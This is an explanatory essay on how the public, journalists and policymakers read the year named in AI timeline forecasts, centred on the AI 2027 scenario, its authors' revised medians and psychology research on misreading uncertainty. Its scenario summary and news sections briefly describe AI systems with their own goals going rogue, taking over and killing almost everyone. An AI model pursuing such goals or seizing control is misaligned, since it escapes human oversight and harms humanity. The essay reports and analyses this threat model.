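# How the public and policymakers read the year named in an AI forecast, and what happens to forecasters when it passes

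## What a year means in an AI forecast

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a defined milestone, such as taking over all of a company's programming. Many forecasters have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most or all cognitive tasks, but definitions differ, and a date means little until the forecaster gives one. The estimate usually spreads probability over many possible years, but other people come to associate it with a single year, the named year. They may read that year as a firm claim that the milestone will be reached by then, which is called a commitment reading. If the year ends without the milestone, the forecaster has to explain a missed date, whatever the year originally meant.

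*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a well-documented case. It presents a scenario, a detailed story of one possible future, in which AI overtakes people at every mental task before the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it online on April 3, 2025. Its lead author, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on it with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

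The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. In Lifland's summary on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*), AI systems speed up progress on AI software by half in early 2026. A year later they are close to automating all coding at the leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, and China steals its model. Over the rest of 2027 the systems improve their own successors in a loop, an "intelligence explosion" that ends in superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the race continues, and AI systems with their own goals kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other the company slows for a few months, and its AI probably has the goals its makers intended.

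Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI, the year by which he gave it even odds of arriving, had been 2027 since late 2022 and was still 2027 when work on the first draft of *AI 2027* began in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, according to the dated record in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The team considered moving the whole story back about a year but decided against it. Kokotajlo later explained that a rewrite would have taken a lot of time without really changing the story's implications, and that he still considered 2027 the single most likely year. He added that they would have rewritten it if the later modeling had made 2027 look implausible. He disclosed the difference in the scenario's first footnote, posted about it, and mentioned it to the journalist Kevin Roose in an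 interview, but he did not expect people to make much of it.

Alexander was blunter at launch, writing in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the scenario stayed centered on 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year "and because it would be annoying to change". His own median was later, and he suggested that readers treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. In November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario's front page saying that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, and that 2027 had been their most likely year while their medians were somewhat later. They had disclosed this gap between most likely year and median early on, but in a footnote, under a title with a year in it, on a page that introduced the story as "our best guess".

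### Distribution, median, mode and interval

A probability distribution shows how likely a forecaster thinks each possible arrival date is, including never. The example below is invented.

| Year | Chance of arriving in that period | Chance of having arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 10% | 12% |
| 2027 | 20% | 32% |
| 2028 | 16% | 48% |
| 2029 | 11% | 59% |
| 2030 | 8% | 67% |
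| 2031 | 6% | 73% |
| 2032 | 5% | 78% |
| 2033 | 4% | 82% |
| 2034 | 3% | 85% |
| 2035 to 2044 | 10% | 95% |
| Later or never | 5% | |

The modal year is the single most likely one, here 2027. The median year is the one by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, here 2029, since the cumulative probability is 48% at the end of 2028. A forecaster with these beliefs can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 68% chance that it will end without the event.

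The mode comes before the median because the distribution is lopsided. An AI milestone that has not happened yet cannot arrive earlier than today, but it could arrive decades late, and those late possibilities make the median later without moving the mode. Alexander's "80th percentile" remark is consistent with this. In the invented distribution, the running total passes 20% during 2027, so only about a fifth of possible futures are faster than one in which the event happens that year, even though 2027 is the mode.

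An interval shows how widely a forecast's probability is spread. An 80% interval excludes the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability. Here it runs from 2026 to about 2039, if the 10% for 2035 to 2044 is spread evenly. Real forecasts have had intervals this wide. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the scenario, listed one model's median for a "superhuman coder" as 2027, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039. Anyone who repeated only the median left out that 14-year range.

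The median also moves later when time passes without the event. Suppose 2026 ends without it and the forecaster learns nothing else. The forecaster drops the 12% assigned to 2025 and 2026 and rescales the remaining 88% to 100%, which moves the median from about March 2029 to about September 2029. If 2027 also passes without the event, the median moves to about November 2030. A revision, meaning a forecaster's published change to an earlier estimate, can therefore give a later date even when the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about how AI develops.

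### Six things a named year can be

The year named in an AI forecast may be the forecaster's median, the year by which they give even odds, or their mode, the year they think most likely. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his mode was 2027. A named year may also be a model's output, the setting of a scenario, a company's target or a deadline for action, and these need not match the speaker's median or mode.

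Even a date calculated by a model can mean more than one thing. A forecaster enters estimates of, say, how fast AI improves at long tasks, and the model produces a date. The AI Futures Project distinguishes the date produced by setting every input to its median from the median date across many simulated runs with varied inputs, and warns that the two can differ significantly. In a hypothetical example, a milestone needs two advances, each with an independent 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If both are set to their median dates, the model gives 2030. But the chance that both have arrived by then is only 25%, so the median of the simulated runs is later.

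A forecaster's own estimate may differ from the model's. In April 2025, two versions of the group's timelines model had medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, while Lifland's own median was 2030. He had allowed for errors in the model and factors it omitted, and gave some weight to other approaches that pointed later. A May 2025 revision moved one model's median from 2027 to 2029. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland wrote in August 2026 that he was glad he had adjusted. Adjustments can go in different directions for different milestones. In January 2026 he put automated coding about a year and a half later than the model did, but AGI about a year and a half earlier, because he thought the model's progress after coding automation was too slow. Several newspapers nonetheless compared an old most-likely year with a new model output as if they were the same kind of number.

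The year in a scenario instead dates events in a story, and the writers must choose particular events even where none is likely. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. For the high-level questions, they tried to write down what they thought most likely. They often could not do this for the details, and he recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals that the AI systems have in the story. Choosing the most likely outcome for each month would also have made the story far too uneventful. If something drastic has a 3% chance of happening in any month, the best guess for every single month is that it will not happen, yet over three years the chance of at least one such event is about two in three.

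The year in a scenario can therefore be right while most of the plot is wrong, or the other way round. The year a story is set in is also harder to change than an estimate. Kokotajlo changed his median with a short post, but Lifland said that changing the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a pretty large amount of work.

A company's target year is when it wants to finish, which can differ from when it expects to. The introduction to *AI 2027* includes both a prediction and an aim from company leaders: the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had predicted AGI within five years, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that his company was setting its sights on superintelligence. If a company sets a year for such an aim, managers can reasonably choose a date they give themselves a one-in-three chance of meeting. They can also miss it on purpose, by deciding that the work should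 go slower.

A deadline for action is the year by which somebody needs to be ready, and it should come from the early part of the distribution. With the invented numbers, a planner who accepts a 12% risk of being caught unprepared has to finish by the end of 2026, more than two years before the median. Some people plan by the median instead. In February 2024, Kokotajlo expected to need his money within about three years because he put the chance of AGI by then at 50%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used 2027 as a deadline for everyone else. They argued that if AI that can replace a company's researchers is coming that year, it is urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi added a caution that applies to any such deadline. A plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also if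 it fails when the crucial events come later.

### Milestone, condition and wording

Two forecasters can name different years and agree completely, because they are dating different events. The AI Futures Project alone uses several milestones:

- An automated coder is AI so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
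- A superhuman AI researcher is reached when a company would rather rely solely on automated researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses this definition when it gives dates for AGI.

The superhuman coder milestone of 2025 was similar to the automated coder milestone but somewhat more demanding. In January 2026 Lifland's median was early 2032 for automated coding and January 2035 for AGI, so "Lifland's date" could have meant either. thezvi lists other events that people mean when they give a timeline, including the first effects in the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and human extinction.

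A conditional forecast holds only if something else is true, and people can easily drop that condition when they repeat the year. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 70% chance of arriving before 2100 and add that, if it does, the median year is 2060. Repeating only the year makes it sound as if AGI has even odds of arriving by 2060. But the forecaster gives that only a 35% chance, which is half of 70%, and the year of even odds is some years later. The effect is smaller in the invented distribution in the table above, where counting only the cases in which the event arrives before 2045 moves the median from early 2029 to December 2028.

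Forecasters themselves can lose track of the conditions on their forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's group had implied in its supplementary materials that its dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, while some of the authors were explicitly assuming there would be none. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the group's dates conditional, from August 2026, on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it, the named year no longer applies.

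It also matters whether the question asks for a year or a probability. The oldest entries in Kokotajlo's record show how imprecise it is to convert one into the other. In 2018, on the forecasting website Metaculus, he gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, which the AI Futures Project later read as a median of perhaps 2070. In early 2020 he raised the figure to 40%, which the project read as a median of perhaps 2050. The ten-point increase moved the estimated median twenty years earlier, mostly because of guesses about the shape of the distribution after 2040. The record also includes his November 2020 forecast of a 50% chance that a "point of no return", a different event from AGI, would come by 2030. Even a year given on its own is ambiguous, since the project treats "2030" as the middle of 2030, but a listener might think of its first or last day.

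### How the authors' estimates have moved

All this makes a series of revisions harder to interpret than it looks. The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians, except in the row for November 2026, which gives a probability. The AGI figures up to January 2026 come from the record described above. The later medians and both rows on automated coding draw on the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which put the shift for AGI at about a year and a half. Subtracting that shift from the earlier medians gives the April dates for AGI.

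| Date of estimate | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AGI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | AGI | group's range: 35–65% chance before 2028 | group's range: 35–65% chance before 2028 |
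| January 2026 | Automated coding | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coding | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

The forecast dates moved later through January 2026 and earlier from April. The passage of time alone cannot explain the delay, because Kokotajlo's median moved more than two years later in nine months. He wrote in November 2025 that events seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland's changes that year also came from corrections to the group's timelines model and then from early results of its replacement, so changes in modeling explain part of the delay.

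The main evidence behind the April 2026 update was a faster trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Both authors had estimated that this length doubles every five and a half months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo had also thought automated coding would require AI that could handle, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three years, but he cut that to one year because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The August update brought the dates slightly closer again.

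The November update was much larger. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speedup as large as the one they now inferred. They announced in the title of a new post that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all". They all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo had previously given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

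The "after all" is a little misleading. In April 2025, "AI 2027" named 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, though its authors' median estimates were later. In November 2026 they called 2027 the probable year for a narrower milestone, on a stated condition, and rated AGI before 2028 as somewhere between unlikely and likely. The newer claim about AI researchers is much closer to what many people would have taken the old title to mean.

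The estimate is also new and open to dispute. The authors published it quickly and warned that it might contain modeling errors, though they thought these unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. The methods they listed gave dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. thezvi agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%, and worried that some people were already treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

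## How the public reads a stated year

Someone who hears "2027 is my most likely year" and repeats it as "he says it will happen in 2027" may have misunderstood in one of three ways. They may have taken the year as settled, like the date of an election. They may know the year is uncertain but think it far more probable than it is, because it is the most likely one. Or they may have the probability about right but still hear a promise the forecaster can be held to.

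All three mistakes lead to the commitment reading, and the listener would make much the same complaint in 2028 in each case. A researcher could tell them apart by asking different questions. Asking what other years are possible would show whether the listener noticed any uncertainty. In the invented distribution above, 2027 is the most likely year, with a 20% chance, so asking for the chance of 2027 would show whether the listener overrates it. Asking what the forecaster owes the public if 2027 ends without AGI would show whether the listener heard a promise. Psychologists have good evidence on the first two mistakes, though most of it concerns weather and costs rather than AI.

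### Missing the uncertainty

People make the deterministic construal error when they mistake a statement of uncertainty for a statement of a fixed quantity. Joslyn and Savelli of the University of Washington review the evidence for it in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021). Their classic example is the "cone of uncertainty" on hurricane maps. The cone widens because forecasters are less sure where the storm will be later on, but many people think it shows the storm getting bigger.

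Joslyn and Savelli first noticed the error by accident, in an experiment on temperature forecasts that they published in 2013. Participants saw a forecast temperature in the middle of a bracket whose ends marked an 80% interval, and a prominent key explained each number. Even so, 36% of participants mistook the interval for the day's temperature range, which weather websites often show. They read the top of the bracket as the daytime high and the bottom as the nighttime low. The mistake also led them to make worse decisions about whether to issue a heat or freeze warning.

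The researchers assumed the picture was badly drawn and tried to fix it. They used broken lines, blurred the ends, moved the key inside the forecast and added a separate line for the real change between day and night. They also replaced the bracket with a single temperature and a plus-or-minus figure, so that making the mistake required arithmetic, but people still made it. The error nearly disappeared only when they dropped the picture and gave the same information as text, which 94% of participants read correctly.

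That is mildly good news for AI forecasters, since people usually encounter a named year in words. But the text in the experiment included the interval and its probability, which the title "AI 2027" leaves out.

People can make this error even when a forecast is put into words. Joslyn and Savelli cite a study in which most German respondents thought a 30% chance of rain meant rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time, mistaking a chance of rain for an amount. In another study, even a third of the professional weather forecasters read a stronger color on a map as more rain, when it meant a higher chance of rain.

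The psychological explanation is that one outcome is easier to think about than many outcomes with different chances, and people may simplify before they notice that another reading exists. They also often have to make a yes-or-no decision, which gives them some reason to settle on one outcome. Joslyn and Savelli expect the error to be most common where people are used to seeing fixed facts in the same format. Years seem to fit that description, although this is an inference from their account. Most of the future years people hear about belong to elections, product launches and loan repayments, which have actual dates.

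Some evidence also suggests that a bare year may not sound certain. In the 2013 experiment, participants who saw only a single temperature, with no stated uncertainty, expected a wider range of outcomes than those who saw the 80% interval. In earlier work by the same researchers, people also correctly expected forecasts to be less reliable further ahead. People who hear "2027" in an AI forecast might likewise take it to mean "around 2027".

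It is unclear how far this carries over to AI, because people can compare weather forecasts with the weather every day and learn how large the errors usually are, but they have had no comparable practice with AGI dates. The error may also be more common outside the laboratory. Joslyn and Savelli point out that in most studies, researchers tell participants at the start that they are looking at uncertainty, whereas someone scrolling past a headline is not told this.

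### Overrating the most likely year

A listener who knows that a forecast is uncertain can still badly overestimate the chance of its central value. In *What is a “likely” amount?*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) ran six studies of this with 2,228 lay participants to find out what people mean by "likely" when the answer is an amount. Official scales reserve "likely" for fairly high probabilities, such as 55–80% in US intelligence reports and 66–90% in UN climate panel reports. Those scales make sense for questions with two possible answers, such as whether it will rain.

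In one study, participants saw a bar chart of the possible costs of a Norwegian highway. The tallest bar, in the middle, showed a 15% chance that the highway would cost between £100 million and £110 million. Of those asked whether such costs were likely, 87.5% said yes. Only 24% said the same of costs below £80 million, which had a slightly higher chance of 17%. The researchers asked a separate group for numbers instead of words, and that group's average estimate for the 15% bar was 55%.

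Printing the percentages on the bars made little difference. In another of the studies, 43 people chose just the middle bar as the range of "likely" costs. Only ten of them gave its probability as the 15% or 16% shown on the chart, and most said it was above 50%.

The pattern also held when the middle range was much less probable than either alternative. The researchers divided a forecast of sea level rise into less than 100 centimeters, 100 to 109 centimeters, and more than 109 centimeters. The middle range had a 15% chance and the other two about 42% each. Participants nonetheless agreed most strongly that the middle range was likely. Their estimates averaged 50% for the middle range, 48.5% for the lower and 45.5% for the higher, which adds up to about 144%.

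Teigen and colleagues think that people call an amount likely when it is typical of what might happen. This is a reasonable use of the word, since someone who asks a builder for the likely cost wants a representative figure, not a range wide enough to cover 70% of the possibilities. But people make a mistake when they translate "likely" back into a number. They choose the outcome because it is typical, then give it the 60% or 70% probability that the word suggests in a yes-or-no question.

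Some participants saw no chart, so they most closely resemble someone who hears only a year. The researchers told them that experts considered costs between £90 million and £120 million "most likely", and asked what probability the experts had in mind. The average answer was 75%. In the distribution that other participants saw, costs had about a 42% chance of falling in this range. People who were told "likely" instead of "most likely" gave an average of 71%, so adding "most" made little difference.

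Teigen and colleagues did not test dates or AI, so applying their finding to a modal year is an inference, though a small one. If listeners treat 2027 in the invented distribution as these participants treated the tallest bar, they will call it a likely year and put its chance above 50%, when the forecaster gives it 20%. Some may also read "in 2027" as "by 2027", but the forecaster gives that only 32%, still well below 50%.

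The result may carry over to AI forecasts, mainly because an arrival date is a graded quantity, like a cost or a sea level, and the researchers found the same pattern in several domains. The main reason for caution is that people have opinions about AI. Prior beliefs seem to have mattered even for Norwegian road budgets, about which people probably had few opinions. In a study of 72 psychology students, 72% called costs above £120 million probable, almost as many as the 75% who said so of the middle bar. The researchers suggest that the students expected public projects to go over budget. Similarly, a listener who expects technology companies to run late may find the late end of an AI forecast more believable than its most likely year.

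#### Median and mode

The last of the six studies is relevant to the difference between Kokotajlo's modal year and his median because it used a lopsided distribution. Participants saw the exam scores of 100 students. The most common score was 7, with a 25% chance, and the median was 6, with a 20% chance. About 65% of participants called a 7 likely, and 72% called a 6 likely. Scores from 1 to 4 also had a combined chance of 25%, but only 20% of participants called them likely.

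People therefore used "likely" for both the mode and the median. About 65% answered all three comprehension questions about the chart correctly, and they used the word in the same way as everyone else. This suggests that in April 2025 listeners would have called both 2027 and 2028 likely years, and that the distinction in the scenario's first footnote would have done little to lower the probability they gave to either.

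But the study tested which scores people think should be called "likely", not how they understand "my median is 2028" as opposed to "my most likely year is 2027". A direct test would give one group the median of an AI forecast and another group the mode of the same forecast, then ask both for the chance of AGI by the end of the year they heard. Teigen and colleagues' experiments can't replace that test. Hearing "median" might make people think of a technical estimate and lower their confidence, or they might ignore the word and remember the year.

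Softer wording may not solve the problem. Joslyn and Savelli report that when people translate "possible" into a number, their answers cluster around 5% and 55%. Teigen's earlier work helps explain the split. People who saw that batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours thought it most natural to say that 3.5 hours was "possible", although few batteries lasted that long. When asked for a probability, people often put "possible" at about 50%. A forecaster who says AGI is possible by 2027 may mean that 2027 is at the early edge of the distribution, while a listener takes it to mean a chance of about 50%.

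### Hearing a promise

Someone can know that a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and still expect an apology in 2028 if the event has not happened. That expectation comes more from what people think a speaker commits to by naming a year than from the probability itself.

Teigen and colleagues use the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation to explain why people prefer narrow estimates. People expect a message to contain a useful amount of information. An expert who predicts that a road will cost between nothing and £200 million is almost certain to be right, but gives listeners no useful information. Listeners may apply the same expectation to dates and conclude that an expert who names one year, when thirty are possible, must know enough to justify it. This reasoning is sensible for a train timetable but goes wrong with a scenario, where the year is partly just a setting.

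A company has some control over when it delivers a product, so its target year is partly a plan, and customers and investors have some right to hold the company to it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues are not building AGI, so they can't deliver it. But the public hears both kinds of year in the same debate, often about the same technology, so people could easily treat an outside forecaster's estimate as a delivery date.

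The experiments on weather and costs do not test these arguments. They measured what people thought would happen and how probable they thought it was. To test whether people read a stated year as a promise, a researcher would have to check that participants remembered the stated probability correctly and then ask whether the forecaster had committed to the year. Without that check, a participant who says that the forecaster "promised 2027" might only have forgotten the 20% probability. Measuring loss of trust after a wrong forecast would not answer the question either, since people can stop trusting a forecaster who never promised anything.

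### When the year moves

Forecasters revise their estimates, so many people hear a year that has replaced an earlier one. People tend to expect a revised estimate to keep moving in the same direction, which is called the trend effect. For example, they may expect a chance that has risen to 30% to rise further, and one that has fallen to 30% to keep falling.

The journalist Collins describes experiments by the psychologists Sam Maglio and Evan Polman in *How Changing Predictions Affect Our Decision-Making*. They stopped 76 people on a university campus and told them that scientists had estimated the chance of climate change driving barn swallows to extinction by 2050. The original estimate was 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Everyone then heard that the current estimate was 30%, and rated how close the extinction felt on a seven-point scale.

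The extinction felt 36% closer to people who had heard the chance go up than to those who had heard it go down, and 11% closer than to those who had heard no change. The sample was small, with about 25 people in each group if the groups were equal. But Maglio and Polman found the same basic result for other subjects, including weather forecasts, alien life and new birth control pills. A slight upward revision in the chance that an expensive wine was defective also led shoppers to pick a much cheaper one.

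The barn swallow experiment measured how close the event felt. Maglio and Polman explain that feeling by proposing that people expect the movement to continue, but the evidence for this expectation is less direct.

They also revised probabilities rather than dates, but a later date implies a lower chance of arrival by any given year. Suppose two people hear that a forecaster's median for AGI is 2030, when the first had previously heard 2028 and the second 2032. If the trend effect holds, AGI will feel further away to the first person than to the second, because the first will expect the date to slip again.

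Kokotajlo's record shows how badly extrapolating from a forecaster's revisions can mislead readers. Until January 2026, his median date for AGI was moving later by more than a year for each year that passed. Anyone who extended that trend would have concluded that AGI was never coming, but he then moved the date earlier.

Expecting further delay is sometimes right, though, because a forecast moves later when time passes without the event. In the invented distribution, the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 falls from 59% to 53% if 2026 ends without it and nothing else changes. A listener who expects that chance to keep falling will be right as long as AGI doesn't arrive and nothing else changes.

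This listener leaves out the other possibility, a 12% chance that AGI would arrive by the end of 2026, which would have raised the figure to 100%. Weighting both outcomes gives 12% of 100 plus 88% of about 53, which is the original 59. A consistent forecaster can't expect their probability for a fixed date to rise or fall on average, because if they already knew that new evidence would lower it next month, they should lower it today. Real forecasters may adjust too slowly, which would create a real trend, but a listener can't establish that from two or three revisions.

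The November 2026 update went the other way, bringing the superhuman AI researcher forward to 2027. The milestone should feel closer to people who knew the older date than to people hearing 2027 for the first time, and those who knew the older date should be more willing to believe it will come even sooner. That would fit thezvi's worry about people who were already running ahead of the update. For people who have followed every change since April 2025, the trend effect gives no clear prediction, because the date has moved in both directions.

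### Whether a nearer year worries people more

If people take a named year as a firm claim and believe it, a close year should alarm them more than a distant one. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested a similar idea with 2,440 US adults. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), a notice from Menon's university, UC Merced, gives the abstract of their article in *The Journal of Politics*.

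Menon and Zhang assigned participants at random to four groups in March 2024. Three groups read that experts predicted AI would be able to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses. The three versions differed only in the date, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no timeline. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were and how much they worried. They also rated policies such as job retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

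Shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for any of these policies. Taken together, the three groups that read a timeline were more concerned about unemployment from technology than the group that read none, but no more supportive of the policies. *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a UC Merced press release, calls the increase in concern modest and does not give a figure.

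The release begins by saying that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which doesn't match the abstract, but further down it reports that only the 2060 group was significantly more worried than the group with no timeline. The abstract is the better guide. Reading any forecast of this kind seems to have raised worry a little, and there is no good evidence that a nearer year raised it more.

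The result also doesn't show that 2060 is more frightening than 2026. Only one of those two groups differed reliably from the control group, but the difference between the two may still be due to chance. With four groups of about 610 people each, a standard test comparing two of them has an 80% chance of detecting a small difference of 0.16 standard deviations. The experiment could therefore have missed a slight effect of the year, but probably not a large one.

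According to UC Merced, Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have worried people more because it was more credible than a claim that AI was about to take their jobs. If so, a near date partly fails as a warning because the people it should alarm do not believe it. But their experiment did not test the credibility of expert forecasts, whether participants took the year as a commitment, or whether a median and a most likely year have different effects.

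The flat result has several possible explanations. Participants may have taken "2026" as a firm prediction and dismissed it, or as a rough guess and given it little weight. They may also have believed it but assumed that their own jobs were safe. In that case, their estimates for other people's jobs should have changed considerably, but according to the release, views on when job losses would occur did not meaningfully change. A future version of the study could separate these explanations by asking participants what the experts had claimed and how much they believed it.

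The experiment still suggests that a close year will not, by itself, make the public demand action. It is a limited guide to *AI 2027*, which is a long and vivid story about losing control of AI, while Menon and Zhang's participants read a short text about jobs. They also read it more than a year before the scenario came out, when AI systems could do much less.

### The dates people already have in mind

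People also interpret a named year in light of their own expectations. "2027" will startle someone who thinks AGI is forty years away, but may sound like a delay to someone who expects it next year.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and members of the public about when AI might have experiences of its own. This is a different milestone from AGI, so the survey's dates can't be compared with Kokotajlo's or Lifland's. The survey is useful here because both groups predicted how researchers and the public would answer. Some respondents gave a year for a fixed probability, while others gave a probability for a fixed date.

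Members of the public and researchers each thought that the other group expected conscious machines sooner. When guessing which year each group would name, the public gave median guesses of 2035 for researchers and 2050 for the public, while researchers gave about 2049 for researchers and 2040 for the public. The pattern was the same when they guessed what chance each group would give for a fixed date. On average, the public guessed 48% for researchers and 44% for the public, while researchers guessed 44% for themselves and 53% for the public.

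If the public makes the same assumption about AGI, an early year from an expert will not surprise people much. They may attribute it to how AI experts talk and leave their own expected date unchanged. This is speculative, but it would fit Menon and Zhang's finding that people barely changed their expectations after reading that experts predicted AI would be able to replace workers within two years.

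The survey also shows why "the public expects it in 2050" is nearly as ambiguous as a forecaster's named year. When members of the public guessed what the public would answer, the median guess was 2050, but the mean was 2118 because a few people gave dates centuries away. Half of the guesses lay between 2030 and 2070. A journalist could accurately report either average, and the two stories would differ by 68 years.

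## How news reports change a dated forecast

In April 2025, Kokotajlo gave the New York Times a firmer date than his own forecast supported. The Times reporter Kevin Roose had visited him the week before *AI 2027* came out. In The Star's reprint of Roose's article, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo predicts AI agents that are "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so".

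Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 at the time, so he presumably gave such agents less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The only hedge on the date in his quote is "or so," and the article does not mention his median. Roose's own summary was looser. He wrote that the authors expected AI to surpass human-level intelligence in the next two to three years, which then meant between spring 2027 and spring 2028. That range roughly fits Kokotajlo's median but not Lifland's, which was 2031.

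Kokotajlo also wrote four milestones on a whiteboard for Roose. If current trends held, AI would be a superhuman coder in early 2027, a superhuman AI researcher by mid-2027, and a superintelligent AI researcher in late 2027 or early 2028. Full superintelligence would follow soon after. A reporter who later wrote that Kokotajlo had "predicted 2027" could therefore have meant any of several events.

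Roose's summary of the plot ends in late 2027, with an AI system threatening to go rogue, and doesn't include human extinction. When he asked what life might be like in 2030, Kokotajlo said he wasn't sure, and suggested that people might be dead if the next few years went badly. Roose warned that authors who dramatize their predictions can let measured scenarios "veer into apocalyptic fantasies", and some of the coverage nine months later did become apocalyptic.

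### The January 2026 reports

The AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model at the end of December 2025. According to the Project, the Guardian covered it under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and many other outlets ran versions of the story. They mostly reported that the expected date for AI to write code without human help had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s, and that superintelligence would follow in 2034.

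Several headlines linked 2027 to something much worse than automated coding. The headline of tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("Is the AI apocalypse postponed?"), a Croatian article that credits the Guardian, refers to a man who warned of the end of the world by 2027, but the text gives 2027 only as the most likely year for fully autonomous coding. Bug, also in Croatian, ran an article about Kokotajlo headlined *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027* ("He predicted that AI would destroy humanity by 2027"), but the text links that year to superintelligence.

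Inc, an American business magazine, made the same mistake in the article itself. According to the first sentence of *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo predicted that the world would end in April 2027. According to the second, the authors announced that AI would reach superintelligence by that month and destroy humanity as a result. This doesn't fit any date Kokotajlo gave Roose, since on the whiteboard AI had only reached about the level of superhuman coding by then.

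In AI 2027, AI automates coding in early 2027 and, in one of the two endings, kills almost everyone in 2030. Scott Alexander explained in his launch post on Astral Codex Ten that extinction comes later because a misaligned AI would first have to automate enough of the economy to survive without people. If a news report leaves out the ending in which people survive and the years between superintelligence and extinction, it turns the most likely year for automated coding into the year humanity dies. The title makes this mistake easier to make, since 2027 is the only year in it.

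Outlets that gave a separate date for extinction disagreed about it. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gives 2030 and tportal gives mid-2030, both consistent with the scenario. But Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian article that also credits the Guardian, gives the mid-2030s, as does the Irish site TechCentral.ie. In English, "mid-2030" and "mid-2030s" differ by one letter, but the dates are about five years apart.

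| Outlet | What it attached to 2027 | When humanity dies in the scenario's bad ending |
|---|---|---|
| The Independent | Automated coding, as most likely, then superintelligence | 2030 |
| tportal | Headline: end of the world. Text: automated coding, as most likely | Mid-2030 |
| Antena 3 | Automated coding, as most likely | Mid-2030s |
| TechCentral.ie | Automated coding | Mid-2030s |
| Bug | Headline: destruction of humanity. Text: superintelligence | No date |
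| *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* | Superintelligence and extinction, both by April | April 2027 |

Several of these articles also noted, correctly, that the new forecast had no date for the destruction of humanity. A forecast of when AI will reach certain abilities doesn't need one. In a subheading, Bug announced that AI destruction is no longer predicted, which makes the missing date sound like good news. But Kokotajlo was still pessimistic. Luisa Rodriguez, writing up a podcast interview with him, reports that he expects AI takeover and human extinction by default, and that he gives about 25–30% odds to the better future he has in mind.

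The Independent's headline presents "last technology humanity ever builds" as an expert's warning in a "doom timeline". The expert, Oxford researcher Fazl Barez, did not write the scenario and told the newspaper that he disagreed with its timeline. His warning was also conditional, because he said AI could be the last technology if people don't work out how to make it safe. He called the timing and likelihood of that outcome an open question.

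News coverage similarly changed an earlier forecast by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about AI. He told an interviewer that humanity's remaining time looked more like five years than fifty, and that it could be two years or ten. TweakTown's headline, *experts warn how ai could destroy humankind in just two years*, gives only the shortest of those numbers. It keeps the word "could" but attributes one man's forecast to several experts.

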